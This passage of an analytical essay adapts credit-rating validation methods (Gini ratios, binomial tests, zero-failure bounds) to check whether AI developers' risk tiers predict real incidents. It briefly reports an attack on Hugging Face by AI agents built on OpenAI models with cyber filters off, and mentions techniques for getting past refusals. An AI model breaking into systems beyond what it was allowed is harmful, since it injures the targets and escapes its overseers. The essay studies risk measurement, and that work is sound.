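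The word "model" is also ambiguous, because one name can cover versions with different tools and safeguards. The EU code generally treats all the versions that together create a risk as one model, but uses a single version when comparing models. A backtest should also use single versions where it can, since a version without safeguards may behave very differently from the one customers use. The Hugging Face attack involved agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, with the usual cyber filters switched off. A backtest could count the incident once for each model, and so twice in total, or assign half to each. An unreleased model may not have a tier yet, so there may be no rating to test.

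### Incidents that nobody reports

Developers can see how people use their models, but they rarely see the harm that follows. The victims and police who see that harm usually don't see how the model was used. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and point out that developers, who know the most about the early signs, have the least incentive to report them. Arnold and Llerena expect most incidents to go unreported under the current state laws, and warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) concludes that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

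We could compare models by their recorded incidents if every developer missed the same share, but some developers search for incidents more thoroughly than others. Suppose developer X's model causes 20 incidents and X detects 80% of them, while developer Y's model causes 40 and Y detects 25%. X will record 16 incidents and Y will record 10, so the model that caused twice as many incidents will look safer. Tiers could make this worse. OpenAI's High tier can bring closer monitoring of users, which finds more incidents, so a High model might have more recorded incidents than a lower-tier model partly because of the extra monitoring.

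Near misses are even easier to overlook. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but "ultimately did not", and calls for data on near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident that did happen. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require developers to report near misses in general. One of their examples is Moltbook, an AI agent platform that left its database exposed. Security researchers got about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. Little harm followed, although a criminal could have done a lot of damage with the same access. Near misses like this are worth recording in a separate column, but they should not count as failures.

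### Why the database totals won't do

The best-known count of AI incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes as "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the database's totals at 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. These totals are not the AI equivalent of a default count.

The database covers all kinds of AI and includes cases that nearly caused harm. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart of the same series, gives as examples a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI in American prisons to monitor inmates' calls. Most frontier safety frameworks have no tier for either. Anyone running a backtest would have to go through the entries one by one and keep only those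 that involve a rated model and a relevant kind of harm.

The totals also depend heavily on how incidents are collected. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which improves quality but slows the process. Its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported any AI incidents in each of 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents may have become more concentrated in the same small group of organizations, which the database total can't show.

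Entries also differ in size. A single entry in the AI Incident Database covers both the Hugging Face break-in and reports that the same agents had compromised a customer of a second company and several other accounts. A scam with one victim could also be a single entry. The editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the 2024 total may depend on when someone looks it up. Anyone running a backtest should save a dated copy of the database and note later additions separately.

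The main problem with the totals is that they don't account for how much people used AI. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 (an invented figure), then 362 incidents would mean that the rate per use had fallen by about 22%.

### Exposure

A bank can divide defaults by borrowers, but for AI models there are at least three plausible denominators: model-years (the time each model was in use), the number of users, and the number of agent runs (tasks that a model carries out largely on its own). In an invented example, three models were each on the market for one year. Model A is a very popular assistant, model B is an assistant with a new agent feature that few people have tried, and model C is a coding agent that specialists use all day.

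| Model | Incidents | Users | Agent runs | Incidents per model-year | Per million users | Per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 200 million | 400 million | 12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| B | 4 | 40 million | 10 million | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 6 | 2 million | 300 million | 6 | 3.00 | 0.02 |

Model A has the most incidents per model-year, model C the most per user, and model B the most per run. Model C also has the fewest per run. If C were in a higher tier than A and B, only the count per user would support the ranking.

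Incidents per model-year is the measure closest to what OpenAI's tiers describe, which is the danger from a model as a whole. But it makes popular models look more dangerous, and there are few model-years to count. Incidents per user seems a natural measure of misuse, but comparing models this way assumes that they all attract the same share of criminals. That is unlikely if a developer gives its best hacking model only to customers it has vetted.

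Agent runs are the better measure of exposure for accidents with autonomous models, particularly inside the developer's own company. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, so a count of customers would miss the exposure. But a run can last two minutes or several days, so hours of agent activity are a reasonable alternative. It also isn't obvious how many failures to count in the Hugging Face attack, because about 700 agents joined it, according to Pho, and one could count each agent or the attack as a whole.

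Published figures rarely allow a fair comparison. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show the mental health risk factors mentioned above, and Anthropic's finding of severe "disempowerment potential" (roughly, a risk that users lose their independent judgement) in fewer than 1 in 1,000 Claude conversations. These rates would not be comparable even if they measured the same harm, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations. If users averaged ten conversations a week and each affected user showed signs in only one of them, 0.07% of users would correspond to 0.007% of conversations.

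The developers hold most of the data that would settle this, and they have so far released only one-off snapshots. Outsiders may have to use model-years and rough estimates of users. They should choose their measure before looking at the incidents, because with figures like those in the table, any of the three developers could find a denominator that makes its own model look better than at least one rival's.

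## Discrimination: do higher tiers fail more often?

OpenAI's tiers are ordered but have no failure probabilities attached, so the easiest claim to test is that models in higher tiers fail more often than models in lower ones. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, treats the ranking of a bank's grades as secondary, because a bank that knows each grade's true probability of default can rank the grades correctly. Without such probabilities, we have to test the order of AI tiers directly.

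To check whether borrowers rated as riskier default more often, lenders use a graph called the cumulative accuracy profile and a number that summarizes it, the Gini ratio. Bank supervisors from eleven countries compared this ratio with several alternatives in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005). They preferred the Gini ratio and the closely related AUC, partly because the uncertainty of each is easy to calculate.

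### Drawing the curve

Suppose an analyst lists 40 AI models in January, as a bank lists its borrowers, and checks at the end of the year which models have caused an incident. A model with one or more incidents counts as a single failure. All the figures are invented.

| Tier on 1 January | Models | Failed | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 (most dangerous) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tier 2 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
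| Tier 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

To draw the curve, the analyst starts with the most dangerous tier and works down:

1. Tier 3 contains 5 of the 40 models (12.5%) and 3 of the 4 failures (75%). The first point is 12.5% across and 75% up.
2. Tiers 3 and 2 together contain 20 models (50%) and all 4 failures. The second point is 50% across and 100% up.
3. All three tiers together contain every model and every failure, so the last point is in the top right corner.
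4. Straight lines join the points, starting from the bottom left corner.

If the tiers ranked models no better than chance, 12.5% of the models would on average contain 12.5% of the failures, and the curve would follow the diagonal. A perfect ranking would put the four failing models first, so its curve would reach 100% after a tenth of the models and then stay flat.

The Gini ratio is the area between the register's curve and the diagonal, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the diagonal. If the whole graph has an area of 1, the area under the register's curve is 0.875. Subtracting the 0.5 below the diagonal leaves 0.375. The area between the perfect curve and the diagonal is 0.45, so the Gini ratio is 0.375 / 0.45 = 0.83.

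Analysts describe the perfect curve in different ways. S&P Global, in the appendix to its annual default study, describes it as capturing the whole area above the diagonal, which is 0.5. On that definition, the register would score only 0.75. The difference hardly matters for bonds, because only about 2% of rated companies default in a typical bad year, but it would matter for a small register in which a tenth of the models fail.

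### Counting pairs

The analyst can get the same result without a graph. Take one model that failed and one that survived. The pair scores 1 if the failed model was in the higher tier, 0 if it was in the lower tier, and a half if both were in the same tier. The average score over all such pairs is the AUC, the chance that a failing case has a worse grade than a surviving one, with ties counting half. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a related graph that plots the share of failures caught against the share of survivors wrongly flagged.)

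The register has 4 × 36 = 144 pairs of one failed model and one survivor. A failed model gets one point for each survivor it ranks above and half a point for each tie. Each of the three failed Tier 3 models ranks above 34 survivors and ties with 2, so it gets 35 points, for a total of 105. The failed Tier 2 model ranks above 20 survivors, ties with 14 and ranks below 2, so it gets 27 points. The four models together get 132 points, and the AUC is 132/144 = 0.917.

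A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. To put this on a scale from 0 to 1, we double the AUC and subtract 1:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1 = 2 × 0.917 − 1 = 0.83

In Tasche's equivalent formula, the Gini is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked the wrong way round. Here that is (122 − 2)/144, again 0.83. The other 20 pairs are ties, which count in the denominator but not the numerator and so pull the Gini towards zero.

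### Moving one incident

Incidents are hard to attribute, so the analyst might later learn that a Tier 1 model caused one of the three failures attributed to Tier 3 models. The two remaining failed Tier 3 models would then get 34.5 points each, the Tier 2 model 26 and the Tier 1 model 9.5.

| | Original register | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in Tiers 3, 2 and 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
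| Points out of 144 | 132 | 104.5 |
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.726 |
| Gini | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Chance of doing at least this well by luck | 1 in 590 | 1 in 14 |

Correcting one incident in the register lowers the Gini from 0.83 to 0.45. The last row comes from counting the 91,390 ways to pick 4 failures from 40 models. Only 155 of them (0.17%) give a Gini of 0.83 or more, but 6,680 (7.3%) give 0.45 or more. The original register would therefore be strong evidence that the tiers rank models better than chance, while the corrected result would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

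So four failures may be enough to show that the tiers contain some information, but not how much. The Basel Committee's researchers found that the standard formula for the margin of error needs around 50 defaults to work reasonably well. They also calculated that with 10 defaults and a true AUC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC could be up to 0.54 wide. That is more than 1 on the Gini scale, which is the whole distance from a random ranking to a perfect one.

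The odds in the table also assume that the failures are independent. If the same faulty agent software caused all three Tier 3 failures, they are much weaker evidence than three unrelated failures would be. Credit defaults are not always independent either, and the Basel Committee's researchers warn that this is likely to bias the standard tests.

### S&P's record

S&P publishes a Gini ratio for its ratings every year. For 2024 its one-year global Gini was 89.4%, slightly below the year before. The long-run averages, weighted by the number of companies in each year from 1981 to 2024, are lower:

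| Years between rating and outcome | Average Gini, all companies |
|---|---|
| One | 82.9% |
| Three | 75.1% |
| Five | 71.7% |
| Seven | 69.2% |

(S&P Global Ratings' *This Week In Credit* (2026) lists a newer study, published in March 2026. It covers 2025, when global defaults fell by 19%, according to S&P Global.)

These are good scores. The Basel Committee's researchers reported that Gini ratios in practice tend to fall between 50% and 80%, but cautioned that the ratio depends heavily on which borrowers are in the portfolio.

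Most of the 2024 score comes from the bottom of the scale. Of the 130 defaulters that had a rating on 1 January 2024, 97 were in the lowest grade, CCC/C. S&P's default rates imply that this grade held only about 5% of all rated companies, so the curve's first point is 5% across and 75% up. A scale with only two grades, "CCC/C" and "everyone else", would have had a Gini of about 0.71. This is encouraging for AI tiers because it means a scale with few grades can rank well, provided that the worst grade is small and catches most of the failures.

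The Gini falls over longer periods because companies with good ratings have more time to get into financial trouble. In a separate study of financial firms, S&P Global (2025) found that it drops from 80.4% over one year to 59.7% over seven. An AI model's tier could become outdated much faster than a bond rating, since users keep finding better tools and scaffolding after the model's release. A backtest of AI tiers therefore needs a fixed period, and a year is probably long enough.

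The yearly scores for financial firms also vary more than those for other companies, with a standard deviation of 19.6 percentage points compared with 5.8. One likely reason is that few financial firms default, so a handful of cases can decide a year's score. This problem would be worse for an AI register.

In S&P's data, the date of the list also affects how accurate the ratings look. Three quarters of the 2024 defaulters were in the lowest grade on 1 January, but 91.7% were rated CCC+ or below before they defaulted, because S&P had downgraded some of them in the meantime. A list from just before each default would therefore have made the ratings look better. An earlier list can make them look worse. The Swedish property company Samhallsbyggnadsbolaget i Norden, which first defaulted in March 2024, had an investment-grade rating (BBB- or better) a year earlier but had lost it by 1 January,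 so an analyst using the earlier list would have recorded a much bigger mistake.

S&P counted 145 defaults in 2024 but excluded 15 of them, leaving 130, because those companies had no rating on 1 January. An AI register would need the same rule, which could exclude important cases such as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

### What a good ranking leaves open

The Gini calculation does not use the risk that a developer states for each tier. A scale can therefore rank every model perfectly even if every stated risk is wrong, like the rain forecaster with perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. Suppose the developer of the 40 models had put the yearly chance of an incident at one in a million in Tier 1, two in a million in Tier 2 and three in a million in Tier 3. The Gini would still be 0.83, even though three of the five Tier 3 models failed. It would also be 0.83 if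 the developer had stated 97%, 98% and 99%.

The Gini also doesn't depend on the overall failure rate. If ten times as many models failed next year, but the failures and the survivors were each spread across the tiers in the same proportions as before, the Gini would not change. A regulator who watched only the Gini could therefore miss a large rise in failures.

A rating system that separates high risks from low ones in one setting may not do so in another. Tasche warns that a system can have very little discriminatory power when a lender develops it for one portfolio and uses it on a completely different one. Similarly, OpenAI's cyber tiers might rank models well by criminal misuse but badly by how often agents break into systems on their own.

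### Crowded tiers and padded registers

With three tiers of equal size, about a third of all pairs of models are ties. If most models are in one tier, most pairs are ties. This could easily happen with AI tiers, since by late 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model might be High in cybersecurity.

Suppose the 40 models are split differently, with 4 in Tier 1, 34 in Tier 2 and 2 in Tier 3, and that 0, 3 and 1 fail, respectively. The failure rate still rises with every tier, from 0% to 9% to 50%. But the Gini is only 0.31, because 94 of the 144 pairs are ties. In 47 of the other 50 pairs, the failed model is in the higher tier.

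These tiers rank models well when they separate them, but they seldom do. A scale that makes many distinctions and gets a lot of them wrong could also have a Gini of 0.31. An analyst should therefore publish the number of pairs in the right order, pairs in the wrong order, and ties alongside the Gini. The Gini itself should still include ties, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by putting every model except one obvious danger in the same tier.

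The choice of models can also raise the score. If the analyst adds 100 small, old models to Tier 1 of the original register and none of them fails, the Gini rises from 0.83 to 0.96. The tiers are no better at distinguishing dangerous frontier models, because every new pair compares a failed frontier model with an old model that nobody thought was dangerous. The analyst should decide which models belong in the register before looking at the incidents, and leave out any that no developer would seriously consider for a higher tier.

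### Newer models get higher tiers and more use

Even with an honestly kept register and few ties, differences in usage could inflate the Gini. Newer models tend to be more capable, so they get higher tiers, and more people use them, so they have more chances to cause an incident. The tiers could then appear to predict danger when they only reflect how many people use each model.

Suppose that each of the 40 models causes an average of one incident per billion agent runs, and that they differ only in how much people use them.

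| Tier | Models | Runs per model | Chance that a model fails | Expected failures | Failures in the register | Failures per billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 million | 1% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 100 million | 10% | 1.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 billion | 63% | 3.2 | 3 | 0.60 |

The expected failures almost exactly match those in the original register, so we might see a Gini of 0.83 even if the tiers contained no information about how dangerous a model is to use. Dividing failures by runs removes the apparent gap between Tiers 2 and 3. Tier 1 still looks safest, but its models had only 200 million runs in total, so they would probably have had no failures even if they were no safer than the others.

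Heavy use increases the total harm a model causes, but OpenAI doesn't assign tiers by usage. If usage fully explains why models in higher tiers cause more harm, that pattern isn't evidence that the capability assessments predict harm.

Combining models from different years causes a related problem. All the companies in S&P's list for a given year face the same economic conditions, such as interest rates or a recession. A developer has so few models that an analyst would probably need several years of them to reach 40, and over those years attackers learn to use AI and more people start looking for incidents. Suppose a developer had 20 models in 2024, all in Tier 1, and one failed. In 2026 it had 20 others, all in Tier 2, and five failed. The combined Gini is 0.39, but models from the same year all share a tier, so that score comes entirely from comparing models that faced different conditions.

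The best remedy is to compare only models that were in service in the same year and had similar amounts of use. S&P compares within the same year by calculating a Gini for each year and then averaging them. Applying both conditions to AI models would leave very few pairs, and none in some years.

For a rougher check using the whole register, the analyst ranks the models again, once by release date and once by number of runs, and calculates a Gini for each ranking. If the newest-first ranking does as well as the tiers, there is no evidence that the developer's assessments added any information beyond the release date. The Basel Committee's researchers note that there are good statistical tests for comparing the AUCs of two rating systems, but with four failures, these tests would detect only a very large difference.

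Two other influences are harder to remove, and usage figures don't correct for them. Closer monitoring of higher tiers uncovers more incidents there, which raises the Gini. Stronger safeguards at those tiers prevent incidents and may even reverse the ranking.

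## Calibration: does harm come as often as the tier implies?

To check whether a stated risk of 5% is right, we have to compare the number of failures in each grade with the number predicted, which the Gini ratio doesn't do. OpenAI doesn't attach probabilities to its tiers, so we have to invent some to see how the comparison would work for AI models. Even then, there may be too few models, and incidents may be too rare, for the result to mean much.

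### The comparison that banks have to make

Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, lets some banks calculate how much capital they need from their own estimates of the probability of default (PD). A bank that sets its PDs too low will hold too little capital. These banks must therefore regularly compare defaults with PDs for each grade and show that "realised default rates are within the expected range for that grade" (quoted in Tasche). They also need written standards for when a deviation is large enough to call the estimates into question, and these must account for the business cycle. Banks disclose their PD backtests in a standard Basel Committee template.

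The simplest way to decide whether a default rate is within the expected range is the binomial test:

1. Assume that the stated PD is correct and that borrowers default independently of one another.
2. Calculate the chance that at least as many borrowers would default as actually did. For *k* defaults among *n* borrowers, this is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × PD^*i* × (1 − PD)^(*n* − *i*) for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* borrowers from *n*.
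3. If the chance is below a limit chosen beforehand, usually 5% or 1%, reject the PD as too low.

In Tasche's example, a bank assigns 1,000 borrowers a 1% probability of default, and 19 of them default. If the 1% estimate were right, the chance of 19 or more defaults would be only 0.7%, so the bank should conclude that its forecast was too optimistic.

This version of the test detects only PDs that are too low, which are bank supervisors' main worry. For AI tiers, we would also want to detect risk estimates that a developer has set too high, which we can do by calculating the chance of *k or fewer* failures in the same way.

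### The 40 models again

Suppose the developer of the 40 invented models had stated a yearly chance of an incident for each tier: 1% for Tier 1, 5% for Tier 2 and 20% for Tier 3.

| Tier | Models | Stated risk | Expected failures | Observed failures | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 15 | 5% | 0.75 | 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 3 | 5.8% |
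| All | 40 | | 1.95 | 4 | 12% |

Overall, twice as many models failed as the developer predicted, and in Tier 3, three times as many did. But the binomial test does not reject any of the stated risks at the 5% level. Tier 3 comes closest, with *p* = 0.058.

Five models are too few to show that the stated risk of 20% is about right. The test rejects that figure only if at least four of them fail. If the true risk were 60%, four or more would fail about one time in three, so the test would usually miss a risk three times the stated one.

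As with the Gini, a single incident can change the result. If an investigator attributed one of the three Tier 3 failures to another company's model, the *p*-value would rise from 0.058 to 0.26. If a fourth Tier 3 failure were discovered, the *p*-value would fall to 0.007, and the developer's 20% would look far too low.

Testing each tier separately creates a further problem, because each test can raise a false alarm. A bank that tests twenty grades at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if all its PDs are correct. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test avoids this by combining the grades into one test. It squares the gap between expected and observed defaults in each grade, divides by the variance that the PD implies, and adds up the results. For the 40 models the total is 5.3, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.15. But Tasche warns that the approximation behind this test can be poor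 for grades with few borrowers, and five models in a tier is certainly few. The 12% in the last row of the table is a better guide because it is exact.

### A letter grade does not fix a default rate

AI tiers are not alone in lacking a stated frequency. Agency ratings are mainly a ranking too, and the records of S&P Global show how much the default rate within one grade can vary:

| Grade | 2009 | 2021 | Average, 1981–2024 | Lowest and highest year |
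|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.14% | 0.00% to 0.99% |
| BB | 0.76% | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.00% to 4.24% |
| B | 10.87% | 0.52% | 2.93% | 0.25% to 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 49.46% | 10.96% | 26.12% | 0.00% to 49.46% |

In 2009, after the financial crisis, almost half of the companies in the lowest grade, CCC/C, defaulted. In 2021, when interest rates were very low and governments were supporting the economy, only about one in nine did. A company rated B at the start of 2009 was about as likely to default within the year as one rated CCC/C at the start of 2021. The ranking still held in both years, since no grade had fewer defaults than a higher one.

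S&P did not promise that 26% of CCC/C companies would default every year, and such a promise would have failed in most years. KBRA, another rating agency, applies a similarly modest standard to its own record from 2011 to 2025, which it calls "directionally consistent" with what one would expect from the ratings. This standard is much easier to meet than the test applied to a bank's estimated probabilities of default.

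Part of the variation comes from a choice about what a grade should respond to. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision distinguishes two approaches, although many real systems fall somewhere between them:

- **Point-in-time** grades use everything known about current conditions. When a recession starts, the bank moves many borrowers to worse grades, and the risk within each grade stays roughly constant.
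- **Through-the-cycle** grades mostly ignore the state of the economy. Borrowers keep their grades in a recession, and the risk within each grade rises.

S&P's corporate ratings are mainly through-the-cycle, with limited adjustments for current conditions. American banks tend to pay more attention to the present.

An analyst has to know which kind of grade they are testing. A through-the-cycle grade with an average default rate of 3% might see 1% of borrowers default in a boom and 6% in a recession, and neither result would show that the bank had misjudged its borrowers. The Basel Committee's researchers found that the long-run average for such a grade is a poor forecast for any particular year, because it is too high in a strong economy and too low in a weak one.

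OpenAI's capability tiers are closer to through-the-cycle grades. A model's tier depends on what the model can do, so it stays the same when more criminals start using AI or software companies get better at fixing flaws, even though both would change the number of incidents. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more like point-in-time grades, since the company revises them every few months and has raised a risk grade in response to recent incidents.

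Recessions end, so a bank can average its default rates over a full cycle and expect the next cycle to be roughly similar. But there is no obvious reason to expect AI incident rates to return to an earlier level. If the rate in a tier rose from 2% to 4% to 8% over three years because attackers were learning, the average of 4.7% would be a poor estimate of the fourth year's rate. A developer that wanted to state a risk for each tier would therefore have to date each estimate and update it regularly.

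### AAA, and High in two different fields

The same letter can also mean different risks for different kinds of debt in the same period. Rating agencies grade companies, but they also grade structured finance, which consists of securities that pay out from a pool of loans such as mortgages. According to S&P Global's long-run averages, 0.34% of companies rated AAA defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of structured-finance securities rated AAA. An investor who treated the two AAAs as equally safe would have underestimated the risk of the second by a factor of ten. (Lenient grading, which a later section covers, is part of the explanation.)

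OpenAI uses the label High for both biology and cybersecurity. In both areas, the label means that a model significantly increases an existing risk, and the same definition of severe harm applies. But the increase is relative to the previous risk, and cyberattacks are far more common than biological attacks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI there would be one serious biological attack every hundred years and 200 serious cyberattacks every year. If a High model doubled both, it would add one biological attack per century and 200 cyberattacks per year. "Significantly increases existing risk" would describe both equally well, even though an analyst would see the cyberattacks within days and might never see a biological one. One biological attack might kill more people than all the cyberattacks together, which could offset the difference in frequency, but OpenAI's tiers include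 no rule for weighing severity against frequency.

The ratings may also rest on different evidence. ChatGPT agent's High rating in biology, for instance, was precautionary. A group of models rated High because testers had seen them break into well-defended systems would contain fewer models below the High threshold than a group rated High as a precaution.

I see no good reason to treat High in biology and High in cyber as the same level of risk, so an analyst should calculate a separate incident rate for each. Suppose ten models are High in cyber and two of them cause a cyber incident, while ten others are High in biology and none causes a biological incident. The combined rate is 10%, which is half the cyber rate and is not a useful estimate of the biology rate. The drawback is that splitting the models leaves even fewer in each group.

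### What a clean record rules out

For severe harm, the analyst will most likely have no failures to count. An observed rate of zero does not mean that the risk is zero, but the analyst can calculate the highest risk reasonably compatible with having seen no failures.

If each model has a yearly risk *p* and the models fail independently, the chance of getting through *n* model-years without an incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

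(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean model-years | 95% upper bound on yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A handy approximation for the longer records is 3 divided by the number of model-years.

Tier 1 in the invented register had 20 models and no failures in a year. That record is consistent with the developer's stated risk of 1%, but also with a risk of 13%. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1%, the developer would need 299 model-years without a failure. With 30 comparable models in service, that would take ten years, by which time the models and the people using them for attacks would have changed greatly. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, which is still high for an event that could kill thousands of people, would take about 30,000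 model-years without a failure.

The 13.9% bound is the highest risk that 20 clean model-years do not rule out, not a best guess at the risk. But a developer who cited those 20 years as proof that its safeguards had made the model safe would be claiming far more than the record supports.

Counting agent runs instead of model-years adds no evidence about the total number of incidents to expect. Suppose the same 20 models had carried out 2 billion runs with no incidents. The upper bound would be about 1.5 incidents per billion runs, or up to three incidents if the models carry out another 2 billion runs next year. The 20 model-years give almost the same total, since 20 × 13.9% is 2.8. With either denominator, a clean record is compatible with about three incidents over the next period with the same exposure. Runs are still useful for comparing models with different amounts of use.

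A clean record can refute claims that put the risk too high, but never claims that the risk is very low. If a developer had said that models in a tier had a 40% chance of an incident each year, the probability of ten clean model-years would be only 0.6%, and we could reject the claim. We could not reject a stated risk of 20%, because the probability would then be 11%.

### Pooling evidence across tiers

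Banks face the same difficulty with governments, other banks and large specialised loans, where years can pass without a default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed a method called most prudent estimation, which gets tighter bounds by assuming that the bank has ranked its grades in the right order of risk.

Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, with A the safest. Nobody defaults during the year. Since the order is assumed to be right, a borrower in A can be no riskier than one in B, who can be no riskier than one in C. The method then finds the most pessimistic risk for each grade that respects this order:

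1. The worst case for A is that its borrowers are exactly as risky as those in B and C. All 800 borrowers then have the same PD, so the bank can use all 800 clean records to limit it.
2. B can be as risky as C, but the worst case for B does not require A to be equally bad. The bank therefore uses the 700 borrowers in B and C.
3. No grade below C limits how risky C can be, so the bank uses only C's own 300 borrowers.

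Each bound comes from the formula in the last section, with these numbers as *n*. The last column shows what the bank would get if it looked at each grade alone.

| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers used | 50% bound | 95% bound | 95% bound from the grade alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.09% | 0.37% | 2.95% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.10% | 0.43% | 0.75% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.23% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

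Grade A benefits most. On its own, it would have the highest bound of the three grades only because it has the fewest borrowers, which would make no sense for the safest grade.

The confidence level also matters a lot, because the 95% bounds are about four times as high as the 50% bounds. A bank cannot choose between them on statistical grounds alone. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels for banks. A higher level seems appropriate for a risk of mass casualties, because underestimating it is much worse than overestimating it.

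Suppose a developer has 10 model-years in Tier 1, 20 in Tier 2 and 10 in Tier 3, with no harm in any of them. Tier 1 corresponds to grade A.

| Tier | Clean model-years | Model-years used | 95% bound | 95% bound from the tier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 7.2% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

Pooling data across the register lowers the bound for Tier 1 from 25.9% to 7.2%, but it does not lower the bound for Tier 3, which contains the most dangerous models and the ones we most want to know about.

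The improvement also depends entirely on the tiers being in the right order, which a record with no failures cannot confirm. The Gini cannot be calculated without at least one failure, because it compares failed models with surviving ones. The order of incident rates could be wrong even if the developer judged every model's capabilities correctly, since models in higher tiers have stronger safeguards. If Tier 1 models were more likely to cause incidents than Tier 3 models, the 7.2% would be unjustified, and we would be back to 25.9%.

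The method also works when there are a few failures. In a second version of the example, two borrowers in B and one in C default. The bank counts all three defaults when it calculates the bound for A, even though nobody in A defaulted, and the 95% bounds rise to 0.97%, 1.10% and 1.57%. Pluto and Tasche acknowledge that such figures may seem too conservative to practitioners. Only 0.375% of the borrowers defaulted, yet every grade's bound is higher than that, even at the 50% level. They suggest scaling all the bounds down by a common factor. The factor could be chosen so that the average bound matches the actual default rate, which removes all the caution, but they prefer to match an upper bound for the whole portfolio.

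For the 40-model register, which has four failures, most prudent estimation makes the Tier 1 bound looser. It gives a bound of about 21%, because it adds the four failures from the other tiers, while Tier 1's 20 model-years without a failure give 13.9% by themselves. The method is therefore mainly useful when a register has no failures, or very few in the higher tiers.

Pluto and Tasche doubted that their method would add much to a backtest. They designed it to produce cautious PDs, and expected that the average PDs banks assign to their grades would normally be well below the bounds. The bounds add little here too, because stated risks of 1%, 5% and 20% for the three clean tiers are all below them, and so are risks of 0.001%, 0.002% and 0.003%. The bounds are more useful for judging how much a developer can claim from its record than for testing the risks it has stated.

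### When failures share a cause

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, which is as doubtful for AI incidents as for loan defaults. For example, one model may be a later version of another, or a new method of getting past refusals may work on several models at once.

Suppose the 20 clean models in Tier 1 come from five families of four, and the models in a family always fail or survive together. Then there are only five independent results, and the upper bound rises from 13.9% to 45%.

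Credit models use a less extreme form of dependence. They describe the change in the value of each borrower's assets as

√*ρ* × *X* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ε*

where *X* is a factor common to all borrowers, such as the economy, and *ε* is that borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if the result falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that the overall chance of default equals the PD. The number *ρ*, called the asset correlation, says how much the common factor matters. At 0 the borrowers are independent, and at 1 they all default together.

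Even a small correlation changes the binomial test a great deal. For the bank in Tasche's example, an asset correlation of 5% raises the chance of 19 or more defaults from 0.7% to 11.1%, and the bank can keep its forecast. The Basel Committee's researchers calculated how many defaults it takes to reject a PD of 1% with 99% confidence:

| Asset correlation | 100 borrowers (1 default expected) | 1,000 borrowers (10 expected) | 10,000 borrowers (100 expected) |
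|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 19 | 125 |
| 5% | 6 | 35 | 322 |
| 10% | 7 | 49 | 470 |
| 20% | 10 | 77 | 755 |

If borrowers default independently, having more of them makes the test more sensitive. The test rejects the predicted default rate when 1.9% of 1,000 borrowers default, but needs only 1.25% of 10,000. With a correlation of 20%, the threshold falls only from 7.7% to 7.55%, because one year of data gives a bank only one value of the common factor, however many customers it has. For AI, a large register from a single year could therefore be much less informative than its size suggests.

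The researchers concluded that there were "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration". A test that ignores correlation raises too many false alarms, while one that allows for it catches only obvious errors. They suggested treating a failed binomial test as an early warning, a reason to examine the rating system more closely but not to reject it immediately. This rule seems sensible for AI tiers too. In the 40-model register, a correlation of 12% would raise the chance of three or more failures in Tier 3 from 5.8% to 8.4%.

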